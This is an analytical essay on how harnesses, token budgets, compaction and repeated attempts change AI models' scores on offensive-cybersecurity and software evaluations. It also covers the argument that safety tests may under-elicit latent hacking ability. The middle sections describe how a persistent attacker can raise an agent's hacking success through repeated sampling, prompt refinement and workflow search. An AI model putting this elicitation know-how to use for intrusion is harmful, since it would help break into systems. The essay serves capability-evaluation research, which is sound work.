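The Warwick paper also cites competitors who reported a sudden improvement in early 2026. It links the improvement more to larger context windows than to any particular model release, and treats this as support for its view that the move to agents mattered more than better models. But the context window is a property of the model, and a harness can only manage that space, not enlarge it. The improvement may instead reflect an interaction between model and harness, in which harnesses built for long attempts became much more useful once models could read the whole record.

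An obvious next experiment would be to run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.5 on the XBOW tasks. However good the harness, the gain over plain Codex would probably be small, because plain Codex already solves 96 of the 104 tasks in a single pass. That leaves room to gain at most eight tasks, fewer than MAPTA's ten-task lead over Codex with GPT-5. A harder test set would better show what the specialised harnesses add.

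## Older and newer models with larger budgets

Dhakal and colleagues let GPT-5.5 spend more than six times as much per task as GPT-5, so they had to check how much of its lead came from the extra spending. The budget, like the model and the harness, can differ between an old score and a new one. Evaluators may set it in tokens, turns, dollars or hours. It is the easiest of the three to change, since raising a limit takes no technical skill.

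### Why long attempts need compaction

On every turn, the harness sends the record back to the model, which rereads it. Suppose the record grows by 2,000 tokens a turn and the model's context window holds 200,000. After 50 turns the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. After 100 turns it has read about 10 million, and the record fills the window. A harness that stops at that point can't use any more tokens, so raising the limit to 50 million would change nothing, and the model would seem to have reached its best possible performance. If the harness instead compacts the record to a 20,000-token summary whenever the window fills, 50 million tokens last for about 460 turns.

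Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* when they allowed an agent more rounds. The context window restricted the agent, especially when the harness could not shorten the record.

Compaction doesn't help a model that has stopped making progress. In the joint exercise by government institutes, model E often used up its tokens on Cybench without solving more tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that model E made exactly the same tool call at least three turns in a row in 29% of its attempts, compared with 12% for model F. Both models made most of their gains before one million tokens.

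### The AISI and Irregular experiment

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many models used to stop improving early in an attempt because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from mistakes or planned poorly. Evaluators could therefore keep budgets small without missing much. AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true, each using part of its own private set of security tasks. They compared leading models released before November 2025 with ones released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times its usual 2.5 million, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's harness compacted the record of each attempt, and Irregular's did something similar.

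Both groups of models solved more tasks with larger budgets, and the newer group gained more. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The curves show how many attempts had succeeded within each budget. Failed attempts are not retried as the budget grows, so the rise comes only from longer attempts.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. The gains must eventually shrink because the success rate can't exceed 100%. AISI also warns that its samples are too small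 to estimate success rates precisely, and that larger samples could shift the curves.

A smooth curve of this kind can appear even if the agent doesn't get gradually better at each task. The average over all the tasks will rise in this way if each task takes the agent a certain number of tokens and those numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

AISI says it can't precisely separate the effects of harness design and model capability. All the models ran in the same type of harness, so the newer group's larger gain suggests that the ability to use a long attempt depends on the model. To measure the harness's contribution, the researchers would also have had to run both groups without compaction. Even that might not give a single answer, because most of the gain could depend on both compaction and a large budget.

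A retrospective test usually gives an old model a set-up that the new one already had, so any gain narrows the gap between them. In this experiment, the older and newer models both received the larger budget, and the gap widened. A trend line that uses the same small budget for every model may therefore understate recent progress, even if a better harness for the oldest models would make the early part of the line less steep.

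UK AISI found something similar when it compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on a corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Even if GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from the larger budget, it would have completed fewer than three steps, closing very little of the gap with Opus 4.6. The best single run by any model completed 22 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole network.

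### What an extra success costs

A single 50-million-token attempt is fairly inexpensive. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Testing becomes expensive because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that were never going to work. Both organisations found this dip on their difficult tasks and suggest using the dip to choose a budget.

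*Beyond Success Rate* contains the data to test that suggestion. Its authors ran several models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The harness compacted the record when it reached 90% of the context window. They then replayed the finished logs with a limit of $0.80, counting an attempt as a failure if it had spent more than that. The agents didn't know their budget, so a real run with the lower limit should have gone the same way up to the cut-off. *Beyond Success Rate* reports these paired scores:

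| | $0.80 limit | Full budget | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0 |

DeepSeek v4 Pro's zero is not evidence about the model, because its original run had a limit of $0.75 and a replay at $0.80 could not change the result. Many old test logs have the same problem. Researchers can use them to work out what an agent would have scored with a smaller budget, but not with a larger one.

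GPT-5.5's success rate rose little with a larger budget because it had already solved most of the tasks with a small one. Its odds of success still rose by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

Attempts that cost about the same can also differ widely in their number of tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 calls per attempt for about $0.42, and GPT-5.5 averaged 21 for about $0.36. Most models made nearly all their gains within 50 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving tasks after 800. A limit of 100 turns would hardly have affected GPT-5.5 but would have cut off many of DeepSeek v4 Flash's attempts.

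For DeepSeek v4 Flash, the cost per successful attempt was about $0.34 with the $0.80 limit and $0.48 with the full budget. (The paper's own figures, $1.03 and $1.45, are about three times as high, apparently because the cost of three runs was divided by the number of tasks solved in an average run.) Each additional success beyond the $0.80 limit required about $1.50 in extra spending. Stopping at the lower limit therefore makes sense for someone who wants flags as cheaply as possible, but that limit is probably too low for a safety test of what the model can do, because it would miss ten points.

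### Lyptus's longer re-run

Budgets also affect time horizons. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks, with one attempt per task. The study found that the best models of the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes. According to Peters, in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Lyptus Research followed this with a new study involving ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder reports that the new study used 291 tasks and found horizons of roughly three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, with two million tokens per attempt.

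If the two studies were comparable, the horizon would have doubled about five times in a year or less, or at least once every two and a half months. Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. Much of the gap between six minutes and three hours must therefore come from differences in tasks, time estimates or set-ups, so the six-minute figure is a poor guide to what the models of June 2025 could do under the later study's conditions.

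GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon reportedly rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million tokens. This result is harder to interpret than AISI's curves because Lyptus reportedly re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, reports this partial re-run. The Decoder gives the same two horizons but doesn't mention the partial re-run.

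A second attempt can greatly lengthen a model's horizon, even if the token limit stays the same. Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of solving it. A model with a 3.1-hour horizon would then have a 29% chance of solving a task of about 7.5 hours. Two independent attempts would raise that chance to 50%, which would make its horizon about 7.5 hours. This increase of about 4.4 hours is more than half of the reported gain.

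This calculation probably overstates the effect, because a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. In the extreme case, repeated attempts always end the same way, so the second attempt adds nothing and the whole gain comes from the extra tokens. The published figures don't show where GPT-5.3 Codex falls between those extremes. A single run of all 291 tasks with ten million tokens would have avoided the problem, since Lyptus could have calculated the two-million-token horizon from the same logs.

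*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, re-ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on every task with 16 hours instead of two. The model succeeded on 47 of the 49 first-tier tasks, up from 42. Because the re-run covered every task, it had no built-in advantage, though two separate runs will still differ by chance.

The researchers attribute the improvement to having more time to build and run attacks rather than to new skill at cryptanalysis. Some of the remaining attacks were sound but needed more than 16 hours of computation. A time limit restricts both the model's own work and the programs the agent runs, so replacing it with a token limit could change which tasks the agent fails.

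### Four ways to spend eight GPU-hours

An attacker can use a larger budget for more than longer attempts. Wei and colleagues gave themselves eight hours on an H100, a processor for AI data centres, which they price at less than $36. They kept one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and started from the harness that came with NYU CTF Bench, without the tool that lets an agent give up. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks reserved for testing, this agent solved 58% in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. The researchers then compared several ways of improving it without help from people or stronger models:

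| | What the budget pays for | Can the attacker use it if the target can't be reset? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | More attempts from the same starting point | No |
| More rounds | A longer single attempt | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | More attempts, each with a prompt revised after the last failure | No |
| Workflow refinement | Trying out new versions of the harness on practice tasks | Yes, after practising elsewhere |

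Repeated sampling and more rounds both raised scores substantially on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, with diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts and up to 30 rounds. Extra rounds helped little when the agent kept issuing the same command, whereas a new attempt started with an empty record and could try a different approach.

In prompt refinement, the model reads the log of its last failed attempt and its earlier prompt revisions, then adds new advice to the task prompt. This requires only one more model call per attempt. Agents solved more tasks this way than with plain repetition over the same number of attempts, and it was the most effective method within the eight-hour budget. Presumably it kept some of what the agent had learned while discarding the long log of the attempt where it got stuck.

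The best result was more than 40% above the 58% baseline in relative terms, which means a score above 81%, or at least eight more of the 36 tasks. But the baseline is the score for one attempt, while prompt refinement allows several. Wei and colleagues note that repeated sampling often follows a curve of the form exp(−*a k*^−*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are positive constants. If *b* were 0.5, an agent that starts at 58% would reach 68% with two attempts, 76% with four and 82% with eight. Eight attempts would therefore give a relative gain of 42% without any change to the prompt. The 40% gain measures what a persistent attacker could get from the model, and only part of it is due to better prompts.

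Workflow refinement uses the budget to improve the harness. The same model proposed new sequences of planning, reasoning and tool use after seeing how earlier versions had scored on 54 practice tasks. It found versions that beat the original, but scores varied a lot between versions. The reported result is the best average among the versions tried, so it may partly reflect luck. The method also needs a lot of computation, because every version has to be tested on the practice tasks. It might compare more favourably with a larger budget, since an attacker only has to run the search once and can then reuse the harness.

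Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, which improved its score on the test tasks but changed the underlying model.

Many real targets can't be reset. A login page may lock an account after several failures, and a failed break-in may alert the defenders. An attacker can't use prompt refinement or repeated sampling on such targets, so the single-attempt score is the relevant one. An attacker who has copied a file to their own computer can keep trying without being locked out or alerting anyone. A single-attempt score from an old test could therefore be about right for targets that can't be reset but much too low for a copied file.

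### How to read an old score at a small budget

An old score shows that the model could solve at least that share of the tasks with that harness and that budget of money or text. Later findings about larger budgets don't make it wrong. The old logs may indicate whether a larger budget would have helped. If the model was still solving tasks shortly before the cut-off, it would probably have solved more in a longer run.

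If the successes had stopped well before the cut-off, as they did for models E and F, more tokens in the same harness would probably have added few. The number of attempts that hit the limit is a worse guide to whether more tokens would help, as model E's results show. Repeated attempts may still help even if longer ones wouldn't. Over ten attempts at each InterCode-CTF task, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found that model E sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 39 of the 79 tasks, and model F on 45. Either model could therefore have solved many more tasks at least once than its average score suggests.

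Some failures are unrelated to the budget. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench in *Beyond Success Rate* because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. A graph of its score against the budget would be flat, as it would be for a model with no hacking skill.

Evaluators sometimes keep budgets small on purpose when comparing models over time. UK AISI still limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness, although it recognises that this lowers the results. Its longest task would take a person 12 hours, and without the limit the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new scores comparable, but only as measures of what each model can do with 2.5 million tokens. The experiment with Irregular suggests that the gap between the models would be larger with 50 million.

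Repeating that experiment with a model from 2023 or 2024 would be fairly simple if the model is still available. One set of long attempts, with compaction and a record of when each success occurred, would also show the model's score at every smaller budget. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks would cost about $2,000.

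## Longer records from software tasks

Software tests cover more of the older models than security tests do, and more software tests include both simple and elaborate harnesses. METR's time-horizon series goes back to models from 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports results for 16 models on 170 tasks, with about eight runs per task. SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix reported problems in open-source code, has scores from minimal loops and from harnesses built by many outside teams.

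Even these records are less complete for older models. Kwa and colleagues had to use substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the originals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks but gave new estimates for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some hadn't been close to the leading models of their time, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the way the harness calls tools.

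### What carries over to security

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists cybersecurity as one of three main kinds of task in the suite, along with software engineering and machine learning, but gives no breakdown. Security tasks may affect the results most in the middle of the range of task lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, only 14 of the original tasks would take a person one to four hours, and most tasks of about that length are capture-the-flag or machine-learning exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The post suggests that this was because most of them were security tasks and Anthropic was wary of training its models to hack. If so, a model's software skill can be a poor guide to its hacking skill.

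Rates of progress seem to carry over from software to security better than absolute levels do. Peters (2025) found in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* that horizons on security tasks doubled about every five months, while Kwa and colleagues found about seven months for software. But the best models in Peters's study had a horizon of only six minutes, while o3 reached 110 minutes on METR's tasks. Even the rates are rough, since UK AISI put the doubling time for its own cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months three months later.

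Software tests can show whether a model does better with an elaborate harness loop than with a simple one, since software and security tasks both need a command line, a usable memory and correctly formatted commands. But these tests don't measure what a model gains from security tools such as those in Kali Linux or Incalmo.

METR also ran something close to a retrospective test by accident. In moving its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the newer Inspect, it ran five models in both on the original 170 tasks. The 50% time horizons, in minutes, were:

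| | Vivaria (older) | Inspect (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores in the two harnesses, and both did better in the older one. METR thinks the older harness and its prompts suited them slightly better. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, had a horizon a third shorter in the newer harness. On the enlarged task set, GPT-4o's gap was only a minute and o3's had disappeared, so the effect is small. Still, a newer harness isn't necessarily better for an old model.

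The new tasks changed the old models' results more than the new software did. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, even though METR tested it in the older software both times. Estimates for newer models mostly rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. A better harness for the old models would have lengthened it.

### Two moving lines on SWE-bench

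The UK AI Security Institute compared SWE-bench scores over time for the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop and the strongest agent, which combined a leading model with the best harness built outside the Institute by that date. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harnesses gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

The Institute doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the simple agent scored 40%, a relative increase of 40% would raise its score to 56%, while an increase of 40 points would raise it to 80%. A relative increase is more likely, because the same publication writes "percentage points" elsewhere when it means them.

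The Institute also reports that, historically, a new model in a minimal loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. In the invented grid from the section on fair re-tests, this corresponds to the new model in the old harness (50%) scoring below the old model in the new harness (60%). The Institute's result therefore means that, starting from the old model in a minimal loop, a better harness added more than a newer model did.

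Both lines switch models whenever a stronger one comes out, and the line for the best agent also switches harnesses. Nobody re-tests the 2023 model in the 2024 harness, so the lines don't show what a still later harness would do for the old model. The best agent is also selected from many entries, which inflates its score just as picking the best of ten prompts would. Its builders may have spent more per task than the Institute did on its simple loop, and they could tune their harness to this one test.

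More recently, the two lines have shown signs of converging. The Institute can't tell whether harnesses now add less, whether scores are nearing the test's maximum, or whether outside developers haven't had time to build good harnesses for the newest models. If developers only need more time, the gap will open again a few months after each release.

The Institute did hold the model fixed in a smaller experiment on its own cyber tasks. Two weeks of concentrated work on the harness's prompts, tools and structure raised one leading model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The new harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed. The main text says the gain was measured on a "development set", but the chart's caption says the team developed the harness on separate tasks. If the main text is right, part of the gain may come from tuning the harness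 to the test tasks.

### METR's work on GPT-4

METR (2024) compared its own harness improvements with OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4. Post-training is further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and use tools. The 195 tasks included programming, server repairs, research questions and estimation problems. Only two were security tasks, both very easy, and they carried 2% of the weight.

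METR first tested two versions of GPT-4 in a basic harness with a command line and Python. The raw version scored 5%, and OpenAI's June 2023 version scored 30%. METR then kept the June version and improved the harness in three steps. It adopted OpenAI's own format for calling tools, then added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and finally had the model generate eight possible actions at a time and a second model pick the best. The final agent scored 38%.

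METR puts the gain from post-training at 26 points, about as much as its final agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own harness work added 8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Each of the two later scores had an interval of six points either way, so the true harness gain could be zero or close to twice the measured gain.

Even 8 points may overstate the harness's contribution. The model that picked the best action was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, so the last step includes some training. That step also uses about twice as many tokens per turn.

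The 26-point figure may also be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also never ran the raw model in the improved harness. The better tools might have helped it a great deal, or it might have been too disorganised to use them.

Palisade's harness nearly doubled the number of hacking tasks that GPT-4o solved. METR gained little because its basic harness had fewer faults to correct. That harness allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and the agents' success rates had levelled off by that limit. Two well-known harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic one with the same model. If METR had started from either of them, it could have reported a much larger gain for the same final agent.

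METR itself expected "substantial headroom to remain". It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and it hadn't tried several obvious techniques.

### Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR checked whether its own general harnesses were limiting the performance of newer models. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate harness. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and still others rate them. Opus 4.5 could use eight million tokens per attempt, and GPT-5 16 million.

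Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap simulates repeating the study with different tasks. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then calculates both time horizons from the new set. It does this thousands of times. METR usually draws families of similar tasks first, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task.

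A share near 50% means that the data don't favour either harness, not that the two are equally good. The share could be 50% if the harnesses were known to be within 1% of each other, or if one might be three times as good as the other and nobody could tell which. The share shows which way the evidence leans relative to its uncertainty, but not how large that uncertainty is.

The 14.5% is weak evidence in favor of Triframe. In a two-sided test, the p-value would be about 0.29. Suppose the ratio of the two horizons were uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. Then 14.5% would mean that the horizon with Codex was about 20% shorter, with a plausible range from 46% shorter to 20% longer. To claim that the two harnesses are practically equal, METR would need to choose a margin in advance, say 20%, and show that the whole range falls inside it. METR claims only that the choice of harness "doesn't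 make a huge difference" for these models.

The comparison has small biases in both directions. METR's early measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does the reverse, so METR compared each coding assistant with the harness that seemed to suit its model better. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help to a nonexistent user, and METR thinks that prompting against giving up early could moderately improve the results. On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised these harnesses for their own models, which METR had not done with its harnesses. A lack of tokens probably didn't hold back the coding assistants, since giving Opus 4.5 four times as many in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

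On other software tasks, Codex does help. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus 2, a harness that offers only a command line:

| | Terminus 2 | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The smaller models gained more, even when measured by the odds of success, which rose by a factor of 1.2 for the largest model and 1.8 for the smallest. Old models may not gain as much, even though they are also weaker, because they have had no training to work in Codex. The small models are new, and OpenAI may have given them that training.

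### Do old models hold large unused ability?

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they do. An "overhang" is ability that a model already has but nobody has yet learned to use. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it. Companies have since moved quickly from each model to the next, and few researchers return to an old one once a better one exists. The author expects people to know far more about how to use today's models in three years, just as they now know more than they did three years ago. If people can't name the undiscovered abilities today, that is therefore weak evidence that there are none. If the author is right, a safety test can clear a model that already has a dangerous ability, unless the testers are better at elicitation than everyone who later works on the model.

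Several replies disagree. One commenter thinks the overhang has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now train models by trial and error on large numbers of tasks, which brings out the capabilities that are easy to elicit. Another says that models fail because of what looks like a lack of intelligence, such as being unable to follow unfamiliar program logic, and that no harness will fix this. A harness built for one kind of task also contains its designer's knowledge, so the designer deserves some of the credit for its results.

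The most concrete objection comes from a commenter who cites METR's 2024 study. The commenter argues that METR worked hard to improve its agents but gained less than it would have by waiting six months for OpenAI to improve its post-training. They take this as some evidence that even the best harness available three years later wouldn't have changed METR's results drastically. They also note that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, compared with 74% in a better set-up.

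METR's numbers support the direction of this argument more than its six-month figure. The 26-point gain includes the change from a raw text predictor to a usable assistant, a change already made in every released model. To measure the gain from waiting, METR would have to compare one released version with a later one. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 would allow that comparison for a three-month wait, but the 26-point figure combines any gain between them with the gain from the earlier change.

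The SWE-bench comparison suggests the opposite. If new models in a minimal loop fell short of the previous generation's best agent, improving the harness was better than keeping the simple loop and waiting for a new model. The two findings are compatible, because one team improved METR's harness and tested it on held-out tasks, whereas many teams competed on SWE-bench and could tune their harnesses to it. Someone who wants one particular result from an old model is more like the SWE-bench teams. Security results also include a case where the newer model did better, with GPT-5.2 in plain Codex scoring slightly above GPT-5 in MAPTA on XBOW.

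The way old models fail gives the overhang argument some support. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 the model kept repeating an action that had failed, and in eight it gave up too early. A harness could detect and interrupt both problems. Among 32 failures by o1, a later model, only two involved repetition, although 16 involved giving up. So training had largely removed one problem that a harness might otherwise have corrected, which may partly explain why the two SWE-bench lines converged. But a model that is stopped from repeating a command may not have a better idea, so these counts are only an upper limit on how many failures such a harness could fix.

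Part of the disagreement is about what counts as using an old model. Even the commenter who makes the six-month argument accepts that reasoning models have much ability that earlier post-training had failed to bring out. Bringing it out took more training, which a harness can't provide. If a model is available only through its developer's interface, a harness test covers most of what an outsider can do. If the weights can be downloaded, an outsider can also train the model, as Zhuo and colleagues did.

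Larger budgets might also reveal unused ability. One sceptic guesses that spending vast amounts of computation per task could give a model the abilities of those released six to 12 months later, but would be too expensive to be practical. UK AISI found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. This is a useful gain, but it doesn't suggest a large amount of unused ability.

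Both sides are less sure about open-ended work. Some commenters blame poor elicitation for many of the mistakes agents make when they run a simulated vending-machine business or pursue loosely defined goals on a computer, because developers have put much less effort into these tasks than into programming. Others reply that models may just be worse at them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, which fits either explanation. The disagreement matters for security because a real break-in is messier than a capture-the-flag task.

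One commenter restates the dispute as a testable question: could the best models from six, 12 or 18 months ago match today's if people got the most out of them? Results from 2023 and 2024 harnesses can't answer this. Neither can METR's comparison of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, because both models were recent when METR tested them. Answering it would require several teams to try to improve an older model's results with a current harness while the model is still available. METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview and the first version of GPT-4 just before OpenAI withdrew them, but had to use the old software.

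## Stating a harness gain as training compute or months

The commenter who thought METR would have gained more by waiting six months was comparing harness work with model progress. Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison, because ten points on one test may take far more progress than ten points on another. Researchers can instead convert a harness gain into training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or into months of model progress. Both conversions also require measuring how fast scores rise as models get larger or newer, and that measurement is often less certain than the harness gain itself.

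### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed improvements that developers add after a model's main training run, including harnesses, prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The improvements targeted different tests, so the researchers needed a common unit. They chose the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise performance as much as the enhancement does. In principle, finding it takes four steps:

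1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If a model in a new harness performs as well as a model with five times its training compute in the old harness, the CEG is 5. The definition assumes compute-optimal training, meaning that developers split the compute between model size and training data in the way that gives the best performance.

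The third step is difficult because nobody is likely to train a large model just to see where its score matches the enhanced model's. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and usually settled for a lower bound. They looked for a smaller model that, with the enhancement, outperformed a larger model without it. If the larger model took ten times as much compute, the CEG is above 10, because ten times the compute wasn't enough to match the enhancement. When the smaller model fell just short, they used the compute ratio as a rough estimate of the CEG. With unenhanced models of at least three sizes, a researcher can also fit a curve of performance against compute and read *C′* from it.

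Most of the enhancements in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some had a CEG above 20. The best example of a harness is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which explores many lines of action and uses feedback to choose between them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the CEG is above 10.

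LATS also called the model up to 80 times per exercise instead of once, because it tried five continuations at each of up to eight levels and made two calls for each continuation. The CEG therefore combines the effect of the harness with that of the extra calls. Extra attempts can produce a large CEG on their own. In another of the survey's examples, a small version of the coding model AlphaCode beat a version with 100 times its training compute when allowed a million candidate solutions instead of a thousand.

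### When a high CEG means little

Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 400 on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. LATS scored 71 and a ReAct agent scored 32, a gain of 39 points. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had outscored GPT-3.5 by 15 points. If every tenfold increase in compute is worth 15 points, 39 points are worth 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the same harness gain would have given a CEG of about 90. The researchers call the estimate very uncertain because they derived the relationship between compute and score from only two models. That relationship also describes models with a plain prompt, while the gain is between two agents.

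A CEG can be high because the enhancement helps a lot or because extra compute helps very little. Davidson and colleagues first estimated that asking a model to reason step by step had a CEG of about 9 or more on several tests. They compared different sizes of Google's PaLM, and the largest was trained on too little data for its size, so scaling up helped less than it should have. With another family of models, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so the formula's result of 0.05 is meaningless.

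Early security tests would produce even stranger results. With Meta's original prompt and one attempt at each buffer overflow task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02. Naptime added 0.69 to GPT-4 Turbo's score. If GPT-4 Turbo had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each tenfold increase added 0.01 to the score, Naptime's CEG would be 10^69. Almost every model scored close to zero on this test, so that figure doesn't measure how much compute Naptime was worth.

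One harness can have different CEGs for different models. Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its CEG for that model was close to 1. When the gain varies with model size, it can reasonably be defined either as how much more compute a model with the old harness would need to catch up, or as how much compute a developer could save by using the new harness. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition and point out that the two can give different numbers.

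They also advise against comparing an agent with a bare model, because on many agent tasks no amount of training compute would let the bare model catch up. They recommend comparing two harnesses on the same agent test instead, but in 2023 they found little data for this. Retrospective tests now provide results for the same model in both harnesses. The comparison would also need results for a larger model in the old harness.

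Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) of a harness's parts doesn't give the CEG of the whole harness. Davidson and colleagues expect the gains from combined enhancements to overlap, as the gains from CTFAgent's two halves did on InterCode-CTF.

### A possible test on security tasks

There seems to be no published CEG for a security benchmark. Wei and colleagues ran a somewhat similar experiment, which compares ways of improving a hacking agent with a fixed amount of compute. But this is compute that an attacker uses after the model has been trained, and the results don't indicate how much larger a model would have to be to do as well without the improvements.

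Developers of leading closed models rarely disclose training compute, so Davidson and colleagues had to use outside estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If such an estimate is wrong by a factor of two, so is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The definition of CEG also requires compute-optimal models, but companies often train small models past the compute-optimal point because small models are cheaper to run.

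Post-training is a further problem because it can give two models with the same training compute very different hacking skills. GPT-5.2 may be better than GPT-5 at hacking because of more compute, better data or more practice with tools, but only the compute belongs in the calculation. Even a small amount of post-training can have a large effect. Extra training on hacking transcripts raised SWE-agent-LM-7B's score on InterCode-CTF from 0% to 46.2%.

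Open models avoid some of these problems. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, have 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta reported training each on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model took roughly six times as much compute. If Llama 3 70B in a new harness beat Llama 3.1 405B in the old one, the new harness's CEG would be above roughly 6.

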